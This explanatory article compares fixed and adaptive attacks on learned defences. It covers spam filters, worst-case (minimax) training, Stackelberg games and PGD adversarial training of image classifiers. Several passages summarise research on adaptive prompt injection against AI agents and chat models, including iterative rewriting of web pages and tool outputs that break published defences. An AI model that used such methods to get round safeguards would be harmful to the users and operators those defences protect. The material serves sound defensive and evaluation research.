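# Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Attacks on Learned Defences, and Why Training Starts from the Strongest Attack

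## Learned defences, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A learned defence is a model or policy trained to keep a system working under attack, whereas older defences follow hand-written rules. The most familiar example is the e-mail spam filter. A mail provider trains a classifier to distinguish messages that users have marked as spam from messages they have kept, and retrains it as new reports come in. Researchers have also built learned defences for image classifiers, federated learning (in which many devices train one model together), control policies, Go programs, chat models and AI agents that use tools. The defender has to choose which attacks to train on. Many defenders begin with the strongest attack they can compute and expect protection against it to cover weaker attacks too. Whether that works depends a good deal on how the attacker can react to the defence.

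### What a defence promises, and how to measure it

A defence is meant to withstand the attacker described in its threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences of machine-learning models, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, there is no way to decide which successful attacks count as failures of the defence. The spam filter's threat model might be that the spammer wants an advertisement for a fake pharmacy to reach the inbox, knows how the filter works, and may change the wording, the layout and the sender's address, but may not break into the provider's servers.

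The attack class is the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Here, it is every message that still advertises the pharmacy. A spammer who bribes one of the provider's engineers may get the mail through, but this does not count as breaking the filter, because bribery is outside the class. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to researchers who attack defences, but add that an attack outside the threat model can still be worth publishing because it exposes a limit on the defence's practical use.

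The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If a spammer sends 1,000 messages and 30 land in inboxes, the rate is 3%. Clean performance is how well the defended system works when nobody attacks it. For the filter, this means how reliably it delivers ordinary mail. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report both measurements. They point out that where attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of clean performance.

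An attack success rate also depends on who picks the messages. A provider can take a sample of last month's spam and count how much of it gets through. That is an average, and a few hundred messages give a fair estimate of it. The worst case is different. Let x be a message the spammer wants to deliver, A(x) the set of permitted rewordings, f the filter, and L a loss equal to 1 when the spam gets through and 0 when it does not. The worst-case measure is then

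mean over x of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′)) ],

which is the success rate of a spammer who always finds the best rewording. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, and Carlini and colleagues see in this the main reason why defences are hard to evaluate. Every practical test replaces the maximum with whatever attack the testers managed to build.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A fixed attack, also called a non-adaptive or static attack, is chosen without regard to the defence or the system's current state. A bulk spammer who buys a template and mails it to ten million addresses is using a fixed attack. An adaptive attack depends on the defence, the system's current state, or both.

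An attack is defence-aware if the attacker designed or optimised it against one particular defence. Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive" in this sense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine published image defences and designed attacks around a weakness that seven of them shared. The attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. A defence-aware attacker does not need a copy of the model. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) describe an adaptive attacker who cannot read the classifier's weights (the numbers that training sets) but can send it inputs, record its answers and train an imitation on them. The attacker then looks for inputs that fool the imitation and tries them on the original. A spammer with a few free mail accounts could do the same to a spam filter.

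An attack is state-responsive if the attacker chooses each action after observing the system's current state or latest output. The spammer sends a message, checks whether it arrived, and uses the result to choose the next one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, separates state-responsiveness from knowledge of the defence. It lists as separate limits of its tests that no attacker fully knew the deployed defence and that no attacker read intermediate replies and changed later turns. Other papers combine the two properties. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of federated learning, describes an adaptive attack as one that fits its moves both to the state of the training process and to the defence in use. This describes the paper's own attacker, which does both, but an attack can have either property,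 both or neither.

| | Ignores the system's state | Responds to the system's state |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the defence** | The spammer mails one bought template to everybody. | A general-purpose mailing program switches templates whenever a message bounces, whatever filter the provider runs. |
| **Tuned to the defence** | The spammer tries many wordings on a copy of the filter, keeps the best and mails it unchanged. | The spammer studies the filter and plans which wording to send after each possible outcome. |

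An attack that is tuned against a defence and then frozen is the easiest to misclassify, because while it runs it looks exactly like a fixed attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which tests how well defences protect web agents, AI programs that operate websites for a user, from deceptive pop-ups. Their non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses a default page. Their adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and rewrites the page for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defended agent. They then showed successful pages, unchanged, to other agents, and many of the attacks still worked. Such a page is defence-aware with respect to the agent that supplied the feedback, but much closer to a fixed attack for the next agent. Whether an attack counts as adaptive therefore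 depends on the defence it is used against, and a set of once-adaptive attacks becomes a static test set when someone replays it against a new defence.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to hide instructions in the text that an AI agent's tools return. In their main comparison, the attacker's weights stayed frozen across defenders, so it was not tuned to each one. Like the mailing program that reacts to bounces, it still adapted within a run, reading the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts before writing the next injection. A further experiment measured the effect of this information, with both the attacker and an agent without defence training frozen. The attack succeeded in 29.57% of cases when the attacker saw neither the agent's actions nor its own earlier attempts, and in 38.75% when it saw both. Nothing else differed, so the gain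 of about nine percentage points came from observation alone. Comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks seldom isolate this effect so well, because the adaptive attacker is often also better trained.

### States, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, has a compact notation for state-responsiveness. The state, s, is everything about the system's current condition that affects what happens next, such as the filter's settings after its latest retraining. An action, a, is one move, such as sending a particular message. The reward is a number that scores each round; the spammer might get 1 for a message that reaches the inbox and 0 otherwise. A policy, π, is a rule that gives every possible action a probability.

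A fixed attack draws its action a from π(a), with the same probabilities in every round. A state-responsive attack draws its action from π(a|s), so the probabilities depend on the current state s. In the federated-learning game of Li and colleagues, the state is the shared model at the start of a round, and the attacker's action is the corrupted updates its devices send. The attacker's reward measures the damage to the model, and the defender's reward rises as the model's error falls.

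A toy filter shows the difference. Suppose the spammer has two templates, A and B, and sends one a day for thirty days. Each night the filter retrains to block only the template sent that day. A spammer who always sends A gets through only on the first day, for a total reward of 1. A spammer who chooses by a fair coin toss each day gets through on the first day and whenever the template differs from the previous day's, for an average total reward of 15.5. A state-responsive spammer checks which template is blocked and sends the other, for a total reward of 30.

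Every π(a) is also a π(a|s) that gives the same probabilities in every state, so the best state-responsive attack does at least as well as the best attack that ignores the state. A particular state-responsive attack can still do worse than a particular attack that ignores the state. For example, a clumsy spammer who reacts to every bounce can easily do worse than a careful one who reacts to none. The best response to a given defence is the attack that benefits the attacker most. Li and colleagues define it as the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ while the defence does not change, where rₜ is the attacker's reward in round t and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Defenders can rarely compute the best response, so they work with the strongest known attack, which is the most damaging one they can find.

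The notation describes only what the attacker observes during the attack. The tuned and frozen message and the bulk template both have the form π(a), but they differ in the search that produced π. Knowledge of the defence can even replace observation. In the toy example, a spammer who knew the retraining rule could plan the schedule A, B, A, B in advance and deliver all thirty messages without checking anything.

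### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The schedule works because the toy filter is predictable. Theorists have settled this point for online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives. They judge an algorithm by how well it handles requests from an imagined adversary. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary must write the whole request sequence in advance, knowing only the algorithm's description, while an adaptive adversary makes each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. The two are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm, since anyone with the description can work out its answers, but their strengths can differ when the algorithm makes random choices.

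*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a very small cache. A computer has two pages of data and room for one of them in fast memory. In each round the adversary requests a page. If the page is not in fast memory, the computer records a miss and tosses a fair coin to decide which page to hold next. An adaptive adversary sees the result and requests the other page, forcing a miss in every round. An oblivious adversary cannot see the toss, so the probability of n misses in a row falls to 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten rounds.

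An oblivious adversary can still know the caching rule and exploit it by alternating between the two pages. If the chance of a miss in one round is p, the page just requested is then in fast memory with probability 1 − p/2. The next request is for the other page, so it misses with that same probability. The chance of a miss settles at two in three, which is worse for the computer than a coin toss but well below the certainty that an adaptive adversary achieves.

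James Aspnes's lecture notes, *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), give an example closer to spam. One kind of search tree stays shallow, and therefore fast, because each item gets a random priority. An adaptive adversary deletes and reinserts an item until it gets a bad priority, then does the same with the next item, until the tree is one long chain. A spammer can use the same method against a randomised filter by resending a message until the filter passes it.

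In *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003), the adversary always knows the description of the algorithm, but only some adversaries also see the outcomes of the algorithm's random choices. In the table's terms, the oblivious adversary is therefore defence-aware but not state-responsive, and the adaptive adversary is both. The theory does not cover the bulk spammer, who knows nothing about the filter.

Theorists do not always assume an adaptive adversary. Chen and colleagues call that model unrealistically strong for many programs, because the real opponent never sees the program's internal coin tosses. Requiring safety against such an adversary would rule out methods that work. Choosing between the models still requires care, because random outcomes can leak. If a coin toss changes how many decisions the adversary gets to make, a plan written in advance can end up correlated with the toss.

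### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that an attacker knows a system's design is older than computers. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a treatise on military cryptography that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, and that its security should depend on the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it needs far longer to design and distribute a new system.

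Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and the defender may keep only small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A filter that makes fresh random choices for each message meets this standard, but one that relies on a hidden list of forbidden words does not, because a spammer can recover the list by testing words one at a time.

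In practice, researchers give the attacker varying amounts of this knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' web-agent benchmark, the attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much effort it takes to break.

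A better-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information, so a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge should also hold against one who knows less. Carlini and colleagues accept this inference, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that it does not hold in actual tests. The standard full-knowledge attacks on neural networks follow gradients, which show how the output shifts as the input changes slightly. Some defences make the gradients unreliable without fixing the network's mistakes, so an attacker who only sends queries may then succeed where the fully informed test failed. Both positions can be right, because a test uses a particular attacker, who may not be the best possible one that the inference assumes.

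### What a test against fixed attacks can show

Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". A spam filter that lets last year's bulk template through has failed, because any spammer can send it, but a filter that stops the template has dealt with only one member of a vast attack class. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack shows a defence can be bypassed, while the defender must show that no attack succeeds. Old attacks also represent the class poorly, since their inventors tuned them against older defences, and a new defence may stop them for reasons that have little to do with security.

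Testing more random samples does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but those odds do not apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for one.

Recent measurements on language models show that adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most. One of the twelve defences repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded against defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports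 a smaller gap, in which a fixed attack had a success rate near zero against a guard and an adaptive attacker succeeded in roughly one episode in three.

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, and a provider whose incoming spam is mostly bulk templates can use them to predict how much will reach its customers this week. But they don't show what will happen after spammers notice the new filter, which a security claim has to cover.

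An adaptive test can also mislead, particularly when the defender has already trained on the attack being used, because the filter may have learned little beyond that attack's quirks. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing only with attacks used in training, even if the attack was the strongest known when training began, because a defence tuned against it has probably made some other attack stronger. The remedy is to test with a held-out attack, which the defender did not train on. The warning applies especially to worst-case training, in which the defender trains against the most damaging attack anyone can find in the attack class. A minimax argument justifies this approach. A bound on the worst attack's damage also bounds the damage of every other attack in the class, but the bound is only as good as the search for the worst attack.

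## The argument for training against the strongest attack

A state-responsive attacker can always ignore the state, so state-responsive attacks include every fixed attack. The minimax argument for a training goal starts from this fact, but it also depends on conditions that often fail in practice.

### From one attack to a whole class

Let U(D, π) be the system's performance when defence D faces attack π, such as the percentage of spam that a filter blocks, and let Π be the attack class. Suppose that the contest is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The attacker's score is then −U(D, π), and the best response to D, written π*, is the attack that makes U(D, π) as small as possible. It follows that

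U(D, π) ≥ U(D, π*) for every π in Π.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the defence's performance against every attack in the class, fixed or state-responsive. A single measurement against the strongest attack therefore gives a lower bound for all the others.

A floor can be correct but worthless, as it is for the toy filter that blocks only the previous day's template. That filter stops 29 of 30 messages from a spammer who always sends A, but none from a spammer who alternates, so its floor is zero. A filter that permanently blocks every template it has seen also stops 29 of 30 messages from the spammer who always sends A. But a spammer with two templates can never get more than two messages past it, so its floor is 28. Testing against the spammer's best response reveals this difference between the filters, which the fixed test does not show.

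Worst-case training looks for the defence with the highest floor:

max over D of [ min over π in Π of U(D, π) ].

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same goal for image classifiers in terms of loss, where lower is better:

min over θ of { mean over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }.

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image, and S for the set of allowed changes. The part in square brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change to one image, and the rest is the defender's search for weights that keep the damage low. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They specify S before training, whereas many earlier defences targeted particular known attacks. If training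 brings the worst-case loss close to zero, almost no image has an allowed change that fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to federated learning by training the defence against attackers that use reinforcement learning. Such an attacker can send any model update, so in principle it can imitate any fixed or adaptive attack with the same goal. It also plans for long-term damage, while many hand-written attacks optimise only one round ahead. Li and colleagues expect training against it to provide a guarantee against "weaker" attacks with similar objectives and a good starting point for adapting to unfamiliar ones.

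### Why the defender moves first

In both formulas the attacker chooses after the defender. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and picks the best reply. This order fits most learned defences. A mail provider, for example, has to switch on a spam filter before it can stop anything, and spammers can then probe it for as long as they like. The attacker still moves last if the defender retrains. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, considers a defender who trains a detector on the benchmark's own attacks. The attacker responds by rerunning the search for attacks against the new detector.

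The model has a longer record in physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on it. One schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns US air marshals to flights. In both, the leader commits to a set of probabilities, and the model assumes that attackers learn them through surveillance. Korzhyk and colleagues add that attackers may skip surveillance when it is costly or when the security measures are hard to see, as with undercover officers. A game in which both sides move at once may then fit better.

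In a finite zero-sum game between two players who may both randomise, the order of moves doesn't affect the result, so the Stackelberg solution, the minimax solution and the Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) all agree. Outside zero-sum games they can differ. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the leader gets 1 when both players move at the same time but 2.5 by publicly committing to a fair coin toss, because the toss makes the follower willing to choose the option that suits the leader. Even when the contest is zero-sum, moving last can give the attacker an advantage against a learned defence, because a provider normally deploys one trained network, not a random draw from many.

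The developer of a chat model still commits before the attacker, because the model's weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, even though the model answers after the attacker writes. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, study the order within the exchange and define a solution in which the model gives its best answer to every possible prompt, including prompts that the current attacker would never send. They prove that if a safe refusal is always available, a model at this solution is safe on every prompt, because it will refuse when nothing else is safe. Computing the exact solution is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turns.

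### Two defences compared

Suppose a provider is choosing between two filters and scores each from 0 to 100. The attack class contains one weak attack and one strong attack, and the attacker may also do nothing.

| | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence A** | 95 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| **Defence B** | 85 | 78 | 70 | 70 |

Worst-case training prefers B, whose floor is 50 points higher. A provider who cares about the average needs to know how often the strong attack comes. Let p be its probability, and suppose that otherwise nobody attacks. The averages are

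A: 95(1 − p) + 20p = 95 − 75p
B: 85(1 − p) + 70p = 85 − 15p

so B is ahead only when 60p > 10, that is, when p exceeds 1/6. If the provider faces the weak attack instead of peace the rest of the time, the averages become 80 − 60p and 78 − 8p, and B is ahead once p exceeds 1/26. The case for B therefore depends on what fills the quiet periods as well as on how often the strong attack comes.

The table also shows that the defence with the highest floor may not be the best against a weaker attack. B's floor guarantees a score of at least 70 against the weak attack, and B scores 78, but A scores 80. A provider who knew it would face only the weak attack should choose A. Worst-case training compares only the defences' lowest scores, so A's extra two points against the weak attack and extra ten when there is no attack do not count.

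Training against the strongest attack can make real systems perform worse under ordinary conditions. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that the worst-case formula does not distinguish between common and rare changes to an image, so the classifier overcompensates for rare ones and loses accuracy on ordinary images. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that control policies trained for the worst case can become too cautious to perform well when attacks are weak or absent.

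An attack outside the class might cut B's score to 30. The figure of 70 was correct but did not cover this attack. If A scores 50 against it, the provider who chose B for safety is worse off. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured a drop of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They trained a classifier against attacks that may change every pixel slightly, and it classified 71.0% of attacked images correctly. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and one that limits only the total change and can therefore alter a few pixels a lot.

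### When the floor holds

The argument covers a weaker attack only if that attack belongs to the class the defender trained on. An attack that does little harm to most systems can still fall outside the class, and so can a combination of attacks that are each inside it. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand either small pixel changes or small rotations and shifts of the image. Accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one type for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine scaled-down versions of both. A defender who wants protection against mixtures has to include them in the class.

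The weaker attacker must also want the same thing as the attacker used in training. Suppose a spammer earns money from pharmacy sales, while the provider loses most when a message steals a customer's password. The spammer's best response is a persuasive advertisement, which does the provider little harm. A password thief can do far more harm with a message that the spammer has no reason to send. Korzhyk and colleagues note that real attackers also weigh the cost of an attack and its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) allows for such differences when training chat models by giving the attacker and the defender separate rewards that need not be opposites.

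Li and colleagues assume strict competitiveness, a slightly looser condition than zero-sum. The defender's reward must equal c times the attacker's reward plus a constant, with c negative, so whatever helps one side hurts the other. An attacker who only wants to ruin the shared model fits this condition. The condition is a stronger assumption for a backdoor attacker, who wants the model to fail only on inputs that carry a secret trigger. Mądry and colleagues avoid the problem by searching for the change that most increases the defender's loss. The resulting floor holds whatever the attacker's motive, but the defender may spend effort on attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

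The training attack also has to be close to the true best response. Any attack that the defender finds does at most as much damage as the best one, so the measured score is at or above the true floor. If the search comes within ε points of the worst case, the floor is at most ε points lower than the measurement, but nobody knows ε. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a search that raises the loss in small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches would do no better, but Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, more damaging changes may exist.

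Training against a weak attack can also make a classifier appear robust when it isn't. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits against three types of pixel change, using attacks that follow gradients. The classifier learned to make the gradients useless for two of the types, so it appeared robust to them, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that use no gradients. Catastrophic overfitting is a related failure in which a classifier trained on a quick one-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to longer searches.

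If one set of attacks contains another, its strongest attack is at least as damaging. The whole argument rests on this fact, which also gives testers a way to catch such failures. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that follow from it. An attacker who can only send queries may beat one who can also read the weights, or random sampling may find errors that a gradient search misses. The success rate may fall when larger changes are allowed, or stay below 100% when there is no limit on the changes. Any of these signs shows that the tester has not found the strongest attack, but a tester can see none of them and still have missed it.

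How well a defence holds up also depends on the attacker's query budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the same defending model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. A floor measured with the smaller budget is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform against an attacker with the larger one.

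The defender must also recompute the attack as the defence changes, because the strongest attack depends on the defence. The toy filter fails because each night's retraining makes the other template the best response. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) gives a safety theorem for chat models that applies to a model and an attacker that have reached an equilibrium. Freezing either side during training removes the guarantee.

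Some evidence suggests that training on fresh attacks helps. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text, searching for new attacks as the model learned. Compared with an earlier defence trained on a fixed attack template, this training alone cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. The new training attacks were also stronger than the old template, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of recomputing attacks from the benefit of using stronger ones.

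Finally, the defence must then stay unchanged, because a floor applies only to one particular set of weights or rules. If the provider retrains the filter on new mail or compresses it to run faster, someone has to measure the floor again. Li and colleagues' meta-Stackelberg defence is designed to change. It starts from a policy trained in simulation and keeps adjusting it during the real attack. The worst-case argument covers only the starting policy. The adjusted policy needs a separate argument, which assumes that the new attack resembles those used in training.

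### Training for the average attack

A defender who doubts that the worst case will come can train for the expected mix of attacks instead. In the Bayesian version of this approach, the defender lists the possible types of attacker, gives each type ξ a probability Q(ξ), and solves

max over D of [ sum over ξ of Q(ξ) · U(D, π*_ξ) ],

where π*_ξ is that type's best response to D. For fixed attacks, the defender simply puts the known attack in place of the best response. Li and colleagues suggest that one natural choice of Q is the frequency of each attack method in past reports. A mail provider with years of logs could estimate it quite well.

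The best reason for using an average is that real attackers often fall short of the worst case. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who wants to feed false readings to a robot may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can interfere. Finding the optimal attack is also difficult and takes computing power that many attackers lack. Preparing only for the worst case lowers the defender's performance even when nobody attacks, by ten points if they choose B in the example above.

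The approach is much weaker when the mix of attacks depends on the defence. Suppose the provider estimates from its logs that p is 1/10. A has the higher average, 87.5 against 83.5, so the provider installs A. Spammers then notice that the strong attack works very well against it and switch. As p rises towards 1, A's average falls towards 20. The provider's estimate was accurate at first, but became wrong because the provider relied on it. The Bayesian formula accounts for how each type of attacker responds to the defence, but keeps the share of each type fixed. It also produces a single policy that does not change when the attacker's behaviour reveals its type. For this reason, Li and colleagues designed their defence to adapt. Liu and colleagues switch between several policies to keep regret low, where regret is the shortfall from the best single policy in hindsight.

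Average scores can also hide weak points. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) varied the weight that training gave to one group of attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A larger weight improved protection against that group and reduced the emphasis on the others, but overall accuracy under attack stayed about the same, so nobody could tell from that figure which attacks the classifier could stop. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a more severe case from Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine attacks at twenty strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even though their average scores had improved.

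Robey and colleagues propose a compromise in which the classifier must withstand all but a small share, ρ, of the allowed changes to each image. With ρ set at 1%, their method beat the others they tested on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points on that measure, and training took considerably less computation than worst-case training. This goal is sensible when the changes come from rain, dust or a faulty camera, but it offers much less protection against a deliberate attacker, who will look for the 1% of changes that the training ignored.

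### Training on many kinds of attack

The other main alternative is broad coverage, where the defender trains on as many kinds of attack as possible, hoping that the defence will generalise. Nasr and colleagues say that three of the twelve defences they attacked were based on this hope.

The best argument for broad coverage is that even a strong attacker may produce only a narrow range of attacks to train on. An attacker rewarded only for success will find one trick that works and keep repeating it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, where they used reinforcement learning to generate attacks on an AI agent and the attacks settled on two templates. After the agent was trained on them, the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average success rate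 over unseen fixed attacks still fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training was useful overall, but it did not guarantee a minimum level of robustness against every kind of attack.

He and colleagues then gave the attacker an extra reward for using strategies that earlier attacks did not explain. Over five phases of training, the success rate of another held-out attack fell from 50% to 20%. Without the extra reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs ended only five points apart, and the run with the extra reward started with a much worse defender, so the trends are clearer evidence for varied attacks than the final scores are.

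A defender can combine coverage with worst-case training by putting several types of attack into one class and training against whichever does most damage to each image. Tramèr and Boneh compared this "max" strategy with an "avg" strategy that trains on every type at once. For the two types of pixel change on CIFAR-10, accuracy against an attacker free to choose either was 61.1% with "max" and 59.4% with "avg". Both were far above the 16.4% of the classifier trained on one type, so widening the class mattered much more than the choice between an average and a maximum. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a weakness of the "max" strategy. If one type of attack nearly always causes the largest loss, "max" training turns into training against that type alone.

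In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, training one classifier against several types of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate classifier for each type, and the computation required grew in proportion to the number of types. They also prove that some combinations of attacks are impossible to defend against. In their simplified model, a classifier can rely on one strong clue or on many weak ones. Small changes spread over all the clues overwhelm the weak ones but barely affect the strong one, while a single concentrated change reverses the strong clue and leaves most of the weak ones intact. No classifier in this model can do better than random guessing on average across the two attacks. A defender in that position has to decide which attack matters more, and training against the stronger one does not settle that question.

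## Image classifiers trained on worst-case pixel changes

Much of what researchers know about worst-case training comes from image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label such as "dog" or "lorry" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, in a way a person would barely notice, to make the classifier choose the wrong label. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on unaltered test photographs to 0.00% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

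### The size limit on changes

The attack class for an image consists of all changes within a size limit, ε. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

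These two limits allow different attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker may move all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels, an ℓ2 change of about 1.7, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each number by only about 2.3 levels, but one who changes a single number can move it by 127 levels. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a floor for one does not establish a floor for the other.

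The limit also has to be small enough for the picture to keep its true label. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label, so that figure must have come from testing with a poor attack.

### Training with projected gradient descent

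The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th colour value, meaning how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε · sign(gᵢ), and the loss then rises by ε · Σ|gᵢ|. FGSM makes this change, which would be the attacker's best response if the loss were linear. But a neural network's loss is curved, so a full-size step can overshoot.

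Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network in this way, with a limit of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, using the network's current weights.
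3. Move each value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any total change larger than 8 levels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with the next batch.

Two colour values in an image are originally 100 and 200, and the random start changes them by +5 and −3. The gradient shows that the loss rises if the first value goes up and the second goes down, so the next step takes the changes to +7 and −5. Another step in the same directions gives +9 and −7, but +9 is over the limit of 8 and becomes +8. The gradient for the second value then changes sign, so the next step returns the second change to −5 while the first stays at +8. The most damaging change to the second value therefore lies between −7 and −5. An FGSM attack that started from the original image with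 the same initial directions would have gone straight to +8 and −8.

In step 5, the network learns from the altered images as if the attacker's changes were fixed, although the attacker would adjust them in response to the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

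The trained network gave the following results on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Attack used in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (the training attack) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The minimax argument predicts this pattern. The single-step attack and the attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than the training attack, and only a longer search did more. Accuracy stayed the same or improved when Mądry and colleagues lowered ε below its training value. Above that value, protection can disappear quickly. For a network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

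The network misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs. Adversarial training also lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs, which was 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

### Training on cheaper attacks

PGD training is slow because every step of the attack needs another gradient calculation. A defender could instead attack another network once and add the altered pictures to the training set. These pictures are a fixed attack because they do not change as the defended network learns. Mądry and colleagues reject training on attacks from similar networks when the attacker can read the weights, because PGD still reliably finds changes that fool the resulting classifier.

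FGSM is a better candidate because the defender can quickly recompute it for the current weights. At small limits, where the loss is almost linear, FGSM finds changes close to those of PGD, so it is a reasonable attack to train on. At a limit of 8 levels, however, Mądry and colleagues found that the network learned to recognise the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

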